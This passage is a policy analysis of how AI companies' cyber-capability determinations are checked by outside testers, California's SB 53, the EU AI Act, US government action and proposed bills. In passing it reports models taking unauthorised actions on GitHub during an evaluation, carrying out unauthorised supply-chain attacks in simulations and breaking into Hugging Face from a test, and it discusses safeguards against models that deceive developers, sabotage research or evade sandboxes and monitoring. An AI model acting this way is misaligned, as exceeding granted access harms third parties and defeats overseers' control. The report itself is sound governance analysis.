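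Giving outside testers deep access is also risky. In one routine cyber evaluation, AISI disabled the developer's filters and allowed internet access, and the model took actions on GitHub, a platform for software developers, that the testers had not authorised. AISI has since tightened its security, and Zero Energy had no internet connection. Outside testers need the same containment as the developer, which limits how many organisations can do the work.

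Time is another constraint. AISI had four days with the pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra, which was enough because the model usually finished within a day. Four days would have been tight for GPT-6 Astra, whose median run lasted almost two days. METR published its conclusion about Anthropic's July models on 5 November, nearly four months after the date in question. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold anyway.

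AISI belongs to a government department, so it does not need OpenAI's business. Irregular is a private company that "worked with OpenAI" on its evaluation. In its account, it praises OpenAI's commitment to testing but does not say who paid for the work. It did publish a conclusion that seems to conflict with OpenAI's verdict, which suggests that it had some freedom. Anthropic bars its formal reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, and its policy advises against using teams that rely "entirely" on continued work with it and similar developers. That wording might still allow a firm that earns most of its income from them.

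The right to publish matters most when the tester disagrees with the developer. For its review of the August report, METR let Anthropic remove non-public information but kept the right to disclose the removals and whether any finding depended on the missing information. This is a reasonable compromise because readers at least learn where information is missing. For example, in its broader assessment of Anthropic's research, METR disclosed that the redactions covered forecasts for future models, which readers would need to judge the November statement.

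AISI has also published unwelcome findings about a model already on sale. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a victim through software or services the victim relies on.

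## What can regulators and the law do about a disputed determination?

Outside testers can publicly disagree with a company's verdict, but they can't make the company act on their objections. A regulator with legal powers might be able to. An early test of this came in February 2026, five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

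The Midas Project, a non-profit group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards are meant to deal with a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. A California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to comply with their published frameworks, so Midas argued that OpenAI had also broken the law.

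OpenAI does not claim that it had these safeguards fully in place. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it monitored internal use only after the fact and that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use. The two sides disagree about whether the framework required more.

The disputed rule is in the framework's table of thresholds. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, one column lists the safeguards, including protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". This entry has no further condition. The column beside it describes the risks. OpenAI wrote there that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, weaken the company's control over every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack,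 without human direction.

OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and reads the condition in the risk column as requiring the safeguard only for models with both abilities. This makes sense as policy, since a model that can't work alone for long is unlikely to sabotage a company from the inside.

Critics read the safeguard column as the list of duties and the risk column as an explanation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on Midas's own tracking, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with Calvin.

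Another part of the framework supports the critics. OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments it can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. A lack of autonomy therefore seems to be one way to meet the requirement in a report that the Safety Advisory Group would review, rather than a reason to skip the report.

Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to judge that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson said internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. Midas objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

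OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High because it could not rule High out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it did not yet have evidence of it. The two abilities overlap, because one way to reach High is to automate a whole attack, which probably takes a good deal of long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model could automate such an attack. If OpenAI had required itself to rule out autonomy too, its own reading might have required the safeguards.

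The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the accusation, and OpenAI does not seem to have published the clarification it promised.

The argument returned in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of Midas, as saying that the model behind the break-in "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asking where the safeguards were. He and others thought the models met the Critical threshold. Johnston conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for doubt, since the break-in might not have involved the most serious flaws. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

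### What California can judge under SB 53

AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the developer sets and assesses its capability thresholds. The law does not specify where a threshold should lie or how much evidence a company needs. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

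Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. Gallagher gives OpenAI's valuation as $730 billion, which is 730,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation. The law does not explain how to count violations, and a court might find several in one release.

SB 53 does not give any official the power to test a model or replace a company's verdict. An early version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement and other provisions to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

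The Attorney General can still challenge a determination indirectly, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts only statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", so honest belief is not enough. Suppose a company announces that its model is below High, but its internal report describes the model breaking into one well-defended network after another. A court could find the announcement unreasonable, and therefore misleading, even if the company followed every step of its framework and the framework's clause on holistic judgment permitted the determination.

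That would work only in a clear case. Experts disagree so widely about cyber risk that a company could usually find a respectable expert to defend its determination. GPT-5.3-Codex is an even harder case for the Attorney General, because OpenAI published the facts that its critics rely on. The accusation depends mainly on the duty to comply with the framework, and a judge would have to decide how to read two columns of a table together.

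SB 53 also covers less hacking than the companies' frameworks do. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model conducts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Expert-level help to a human attacker counts only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that made criminals much better at hacking but left them in charge might fall outside the definition, even though it could reach Google's cyber threshold. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so an efficiently trained model could be good at hacking and not be covered. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

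Employees may be the best source of evidence about a disputed determination. Staff who assess the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who thinks colleagues explained away a worrying result could therefore report it to the Attorney General, who can sue.

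SB 53 also gives state officials some information that the public doesn't get. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions long after a release.

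### Which promises are legally binding?

A company can choose which of its documents counts as its framework under SB 53. In May 2026, OpenAI chose its Frontier Governance Framework. This document omits the misalignment rule from the February dispute and the promise to halt development at Critical, both of which are in OpenAI's older framework. But it describes the two frameworks "together" as OpenAI's practices, so the Attorney General could argue that the older promises still bind the company. That would be a harder case to make than one about a rule in the named document.

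Anthropic similarly wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements and left its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher argues that the compliance framework sets out risk tiers but doesn't commit the company to particular protections at each one. If that is right, Anthropic could put a model in the wrong cyber tier without breaking any promise about how to protect it.

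Midas made a second accusation in September, about the newer OpenAI document. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any of the document's four categories for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

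For cyber, the missing tier makes little practical difference, because OpenAI had announced that Astra was Critical and the top tier is defined in almost the same way. The complaint is stronger for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a separate category. OpenAI does have some room, since its document only commits it to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Still, a regulator can handle this accusation more easily than the February one, because an official can check whether an assessment exists without knowing anything about hacking.

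Companies also have to decide when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Gallagher describes a February 2026 update to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its assessment of the older model still applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher suspects Deep Think had already been running on 3.1 Pro. SB 53 requires a report for any "substantially modified" model, but lets each developer explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial.

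### Lawsuits that do not depend on the framework

The Hugging Face break-in exposed another gap in SB 53. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but most of its definitions of an incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so a break-in that exposes data and hurts nobody can easily fall outside them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers this gap a mistake. OpenAI also asked California for a stronger law in August, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

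State officials turned to consumer-protection and data-privacy laws instead. In early August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states warned OpenAI by letter that it might have broken those laws. They asked the company to preserve its records, including any internal complaints about how it tested models, and to stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely.

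If OpenAI had granted that last request and stopped such tests entirely, it would have known less about Astra in the same week that it first warned the model might be Critical. The company uses these tests to find out whether a model is High or Critical. The attorneys general were right that the testing had been unsafe, but better containment would address that danger while still letting OpenAI find out what its models can do.

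California opened a formal investigation in August. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for information from OpenAI at the end of September. The state sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says the case concerns both deceptive safety claims and public risk.

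A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the safety or comfort of the community. The state can prove one without showing that OpenAI misapplied a threshold, so the discretion OpenAI has under its framework protects it less. But a court could decide the case without ruling on whether any model was High or Critical.

The case could still affect later determinations. If OpenAI rated a model as dangerous and then tested it carelessly, the rating is evidence that the company knew about the danger. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer vague or unwritten verdicts. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring companies to publish assessments and banning misleading ones.

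### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office described a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services that will assess large developers and report each year, but did not mention a power to overturn a company's capability determination. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

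The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed, explains how to do so. Cyber offence is one of the risks it covers. OpenAI's description of this category includes making attacks easier for human criminals, so it is broader than the cyber part of SB 53.

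| Law | Can officials test the verdict itself? | Highest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, though a court could ask whether a published statement was reasonable | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Apparently not | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Yes | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

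Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it ask the company to add protections, restrict the model or withdraw it. Officials could therefore run their own hacking tests on a model that a company had rated below its threshold and act on the results.

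The possible fines are also much larger. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, a 3% fine would be $300 million, or 300 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

Companies that sign the code also agree to send the Commission a report on each covered model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company will document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Those conditions are close to what OpenAI left out of its public account of Astra, which did not explain what result would have changed the verdict. The Commission may therefore be able to follow OpenAI's reasoning better than the public can. Under the code, companies should also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

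The Commission's enforcement powers began a month before Astra's release. No Commission evaluation of a model's hacking ability appears to be public yet, so it is too early to tell how often officials will re-examine a company's determination. The AI Act gives the Commission the authority to disagree with a company, but it does not give the Commission a better way to measure danger.

### Direct action by the US government

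The US federal government moved faster than any of these laws. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes three steps it took in the summer of 2026. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

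According to Lawfare's analysis, the result is a licensing system in practice. A company that expects the government to block its model has good reason to treat a voluntary request as an order.

The public knows little about how cyber risk figured in these decisions. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it explained how its filters sort cyber requests, which suggests that hacking was part of the government's concern. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High rather than Critical, and its framework allowed a general release with safeguards. Officials may have thought the model more dangerous than OpenAI did, doubted the safeguards, or wanted more time to test it. What other developers should learn about what the government will accept depends on which explanation is right.

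Officials have disclosed less about how they judge models than the companies have. OpenAI publishes its definition of Critical and at least some of its test results. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration would not release information about its own framework. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike, or whether they withdrew one company's model and left a rival's available for reasons unrelated to safety.

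Challenging such a decision in court is also difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US statute on export controls, exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedures for judicial review of federal agencies. A company could still argue that the government had violated the Constitution, but it could not simply ask a judge to decide whether the evidence supported the order.

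Speed is the main advantage of this approach. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, while the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex has gone ten months without a public ruling. If a model could break into hospitals and power stations, a lawsuit that ended a year later would be of little use. But the Commerce Department could have acted on the same day and still published a short explanation a few weeks later, leaving out any details that would help attackers.

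### Bills before Congress

Congress is considering more formal powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals as of 4 December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. In October, Politico published a fourth proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The Next Web covered the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

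| Proposal | How officials could intervene | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approve an advanced model before its release | – |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Place government evaluators inside AI companies and block dangerous models | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; developers liable for unintended actions that harm others; most measures start after 18 months |
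| Anthropic's draft | Block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | Evaluators need no licence; overrides some state laws, in wording that Anthropic has promised to rewrite |

The proposals also differ in how they would affect state laws in California and New York. None of the three bills that Transformer compares would override stronger state laws, but Gallagher reports that the White House's March 2026 recommendations called on Congress to override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a bill that followed those recommendations could end the February dispute before any court interprets the disputed clause.

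The burden of proof matters a great deal in a disputed cyber determination. On 7 August, OpenAI could neither show that Astra was Critical nor rule it out. If a company needs approval before release, officials can refuse it until somebody resolves that kind of doubt. But if the government has to convince a judge that a catastrophe is imminent before it can block a release, it would probably fail while the same doubt remained.

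## Do these determinations escape outside accountability, and what would change that?

The power to block a model is only part of accountability. A company is fully accountable for a capability determination when four conditions hold:

- It has a duty to give its reasons.
- Somebody outside the company is able to test them.
- A bad call has consequences for the company.
- Whoever decides does not gain from the answer.

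An arrangement can meet some of these conditions and fail others. When the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the decision came from an agency that sells no AI models and took effect at once, but the public got little explanation. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra, a model it sells, but it published a good deal of evidence, and the UK's AI Security Institute later tested the model.

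### The company judges its own product

Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so GovAI expects it to be "grading its own homework". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also says it is unclear which body at Google could halt a release independently of the executives. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal review by a member of GovAI's team, also criticizes Google for not explaining "who can block a deployment".

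The worry is about companies' incentives more than dishonesty. Suppose, with made-up figures, that wrongly rating a model below a threshold carries a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $500 million. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $50 million. A delay that costs it $200 million in sales would then cost the company more than it saves, even though the delay would prevent far more than $200 million in expected damage.

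Companies can reply that they have internal checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI scored 90% each for having an advisory committee and for board oversight. It scored only 50% for the advisers' ability to challenge management, because leadership can decide without them, and 0% for internal audit. Across all the governance criteria, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%.

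Some of these scores are out of date. Anthropic earned part of its score by informing its Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release, which its policy no longer requires, and Google has since added its short paragraph on governance. The study measured what the companies promised, which may differ from what they do.

Giving OpenAI's advisers a veto, as the Future of Life Institute in effect recommends, would help less than it seems to, because leadership would still choose the advisers and decide whether to renew their terms. A veto would be a stronger check if the board appointed the advisers, or if leadership could not drop a member for giving unwelcome advice.

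### Vague wording can fit any verdict

All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they will tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and Anthropic scored highest. The researchers concluded that such vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. They consider the frameworks more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account.

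*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the watchdog project AI Lab Watch, applied the same criticism to safeguards. It called version 2 better than its predecessor but "underspecified" because OpenAI did not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

Anthropic gives the best reply to this criticism. It writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. A precise rule could turn out to be wrong, and broad wording lets a company respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.

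This is a good reason to keep thresholds broad, but not to leave verdicts unexplained. Vague legal standards such as "reasonable care" work tolerably well because judges publish their reasons and later judges have to deal with them. A company could do something similar. If OpenAI explained why two hardened targets were enough evidence of "many" for Astra, readers could check whether it applied the same reading to the next model. The published reasoning has too many gaps for one verdict to constrain another.

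### The company can rewrite the rules

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development. They called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports overall grades of C+ for Anthropic and C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It adds that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

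These grades are informed opinions. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so the grade partly reflects agreement with a policy position. The panel includes the founder of Encode, the advocacy group that criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The index's section on safety frameworks draws on indicators from SaferAI, the organisation behind the twelve-company study, so the two comparisons do not independently confirm each other.

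The charge about pause commitments is nonetheless accurate for Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to pause in version 3 of its policy. GovAI's first reaction to that version was "rather negative", mainly for this reason. It had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, though, and it came to think that admitting real constraints was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow in practice.

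GovAI also reports Anthropic's argument that the old rules discouraged honest findings. Reaching a higher threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. If a law attached heavier consequences to a threshold but let the company decide whether its model had crossed it, the company would have more reason to say it had not. Stricter consequences therefore require a more independent decision-maker, or at least someone able to check the company's decision.

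The same argument can justify relaxing a rule because the company learned something about the risk, but not because a model is about to break the rule. Eleven days after warning that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework. The new version could be stricter, since OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if a company had to apply the old rules to any model it was already testing when it announced the change.

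### Clauses about competitors

All three companies have clauses that allow them to take less careful competitors into account. These clauses can weaken the protections that follow from a capability determination, but they shouldn't affect the determination itself, because they don't change what a model can do.

| Company | What a competitor's behaviour can justify | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lower safeguards, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones | OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim |
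| Anthropic | Going ahead although the risk from the whole industry is high, because its own models add relatively little | The Risk Report must compare competitors' models, explain how the comparison affected the decision and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public; the board and the Trust must approve if the argument plays a major role |
| Google | A finding that a release adds little risk, because similar public models have weaker safeguards; or lower security for the weights, if it matches what others apply | The usual internal review before release, with no duty to announce that the argument was used |

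The clauses rest on the reasonable idea that if attackers can already get a rival's unprotected model, restricting an equally capable one will mostly inconvenience defenders.

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards slip. Suppose every company blocks 90% of harmful cyber requests until one releases a model that blocks only 50%. Under OpenAI's clause, another company could drop to 55% and still be more protective. Under Google's, a company could argue that even 50% adds little risk. If the first company then drops to 30%, the others can lower their safeguards again. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective limits the size of each drop but not the number of drops. Its condition about overall risk helps only if OpenAI measures the increase from the original level of risk, not from the level after the latest drop.

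OpenAI has a second, less visible way to consider competitors. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other developers protect their models. This provision does not include the three conditions on lowering safeguards. A rival's weak protections could therefore help a release pass the ordinary review without any public announcement.

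Anthropic's version has changed the most. According to GovAI, the original policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed them whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic used to start from strong future protections that it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

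Those promises barely cover hacking. Two of them apply only to models past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better protection if the cost is comparable, but only for the four risks its policy prioritises, which do not include cyber misuse.

None of the three companies appears to have announced that it relaxed cyber safeguards because of a competitor. The lack of an announcement is more reassuring about OpenAI and Anthropic than about Google, because those two would have to disclose such a change in at least some circumstances. OpenAI's explicit clause is the best of the three because a critic could check most of its conditions. Google could easily improve its policy by promising to announce whenever reasoning about competitors affects a release.

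### The case for judgment

People who defend the present system don't have to claim that companies are unbiased. They can argue that the alternatives would produce worse decisions.

Setting a fixed score means guessing months in advance which test will matter. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, relied on tests specified beforehand. Anthropic dropped this approach in October 2024 because it had found that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped its required sixfold safety buffer, because the science was not good enough to support an exact figure. Testing every three months had also led staff to run evaluations frequently instead of improving them. OpenAI has likewise had to retire cyber tests that became too easy.

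The company's staff also have most of the relevant knowledge. They have versions of the model that rarely refuse requests, can watch the model's abilities develop during training, and know which successes came from a broken test. An outside panel would need weeks to learn what they already know, and access to some of the most dangerous software in the world.

The strongest argument for using judgment is that a company can be careful before it has proof, because specialists' concerns can override a test score. Under a rigid rule, a model one point below the threshold would keep its ordinary protections even if every specialist who had used it was alarmed.

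### Does the Astra warning support this?

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is the best available test of that last argument. OpenAI began tightening its controls and warned the public within a day of deciding that it could not rule out Critical capability. No outside panel in this field has worked that fast. On 18 August, OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting its new security standards.

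OpenAI had also prepared stronger protections as its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, and had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution.

The warning shows that judgment permits early caution, but it is weaker evidence that judgment makes caution likely. Outsiders see the warnings a company publishes, but not the times its staff considered a worrying result and decided to do nothing. OpenAI had also just learned that other models had broken into Hugging Face from one of its tests, so it had reasons to tighten security regardless of what Astra could do. It used the same kind of discretion less cautiously with GPT-5.3-Codex, when it treated a lack of evidence for long-range autonomy as a reason to omit a safeguard.

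More importantly, a written rule could have made OpenAI's August precautions compulsory. A rule like Anthropic's old one would have done so, because it counted a model as past a threshold until the company showed otherwise. The Astra case is therefore a good argument against rules that wait for proof of danger, but not against rules that put the burden of proof on the company.

### What could replace or limit the company's judgment?

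Each of the main remedies supplies a different part of accountability.

| Remedy | What it would add | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers fixed in advance | Reasons that outsiders can check | Tests go out of date, and a low bar restricts harmless models |
| Published dissent | A better view of how close the verdict was | Advisers may speak less freely |
| Independent expert panel | Somebody able to test the reasons, and a neutral decider if its vote is binding | Time, secrecy and a shortage of qualified people |
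| Public body that decides | A decider with no sales at stake, and consequences | Slower releases and political pressure |
| Strict liability | Consequences for harm | Payment comes only after the harm |

Anthropic's abandoned tests show what goes wrong with permanent triggers, but a trigger doesn't have to be permanent. A company could set one a few weeks before it tests each model and let it expire afterwards. The trigger could also work in only one direction. Staff could rate a model above the threshold even if its scores were low, but if the model hit the trigger and they rated it below the threshold, they would have to publish the reason. This would leave them free to be cautious and discourage them from using judgment to explain danger away. OpenAI's three tests for GPT-5.3-Codex came close to such a system, because readers could see how narrowly the model had beaten its predecessor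 on one of them.

No company appears to have published dissent from a cyber determination. The closest evidence is SaferAI's pilot study, whose readers could see that the experts had split into two camps only because the researchers published individual answers. A company could publish individual answers without names, although colleagues in an advisory group of six or seven people might guess who disagreed.

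There is more evidence on independent panels, but it is mixed. METR's review of Anthropic's August report shows that outsiders can find a problem that public readers would miss. But qualified people are hard to recruit, as SaferAI found, and conventional expert surveys take months. A standing panel could be quicker if its members already had clearance, secure computers and regular access to the models.

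Outside evaluators' independence would also need protection. The Future of Life Institute has started asking companies about each evaluator's financial and governance ties to them and its commercial dependence on them. Five of the nine companies returned its survey. If the companies paid a review panel through a common fund and could not remove its members, the panel would have less reason to please any one company. Anthropic describes its own outside reviews as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for them. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create these by committing to work with them, which would show potential reviewers that there was demand.

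Strict liability would instead make a company pay for the harm its product causes, even if nobody can prove that it was careless. A court would not have to decide what "hardened" means or whether a verdict was reasonable. In the earlier made-up example, a company that had to pay for all the damage would face an expected loss of $500 million, so the $200 million delay would become the cheaper choice. But a company can't pay out more than it has, and OpenAI's framework is about damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports further objections that the rule could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

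Giving a public body the power to make these determinations would do the most to increase outside accountability. The United States tried something like this in the summer of 2026, when it intervened in releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that the government asked for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to allow for capability assessments. They report that it had issued the earlier directive to Anthropic because of national security concerns about cyber capabilities.

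Those interventions showed that a government can act within days and that companies will comply, but officials published too little for anyone to tell whether the government judges capability better than the companies do. A government sells no models, but it isn't entirely neutral, because its intelligence agencies may want a model that is good at hacking and it may prefer one domestic company to another. If officials made these determinations, the law would still need to require them to publish their reasons and to allow appeals. The bills now before Congress differ on how much officials would have to prove.

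Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately judge developers' safety arguments. One reason it gives, which applies to all three companies, is that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. If this judging is done through national regulation, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence and spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

In the shorter term, Anthropic suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review such arguments and enforce high standards through voluntary agreements. Anthropic could agree now, without a new law, to hold back a model's general release until a named auditor accepts its cyber assessment. So far it has offered outside reviewers only the right to publish their opinions.
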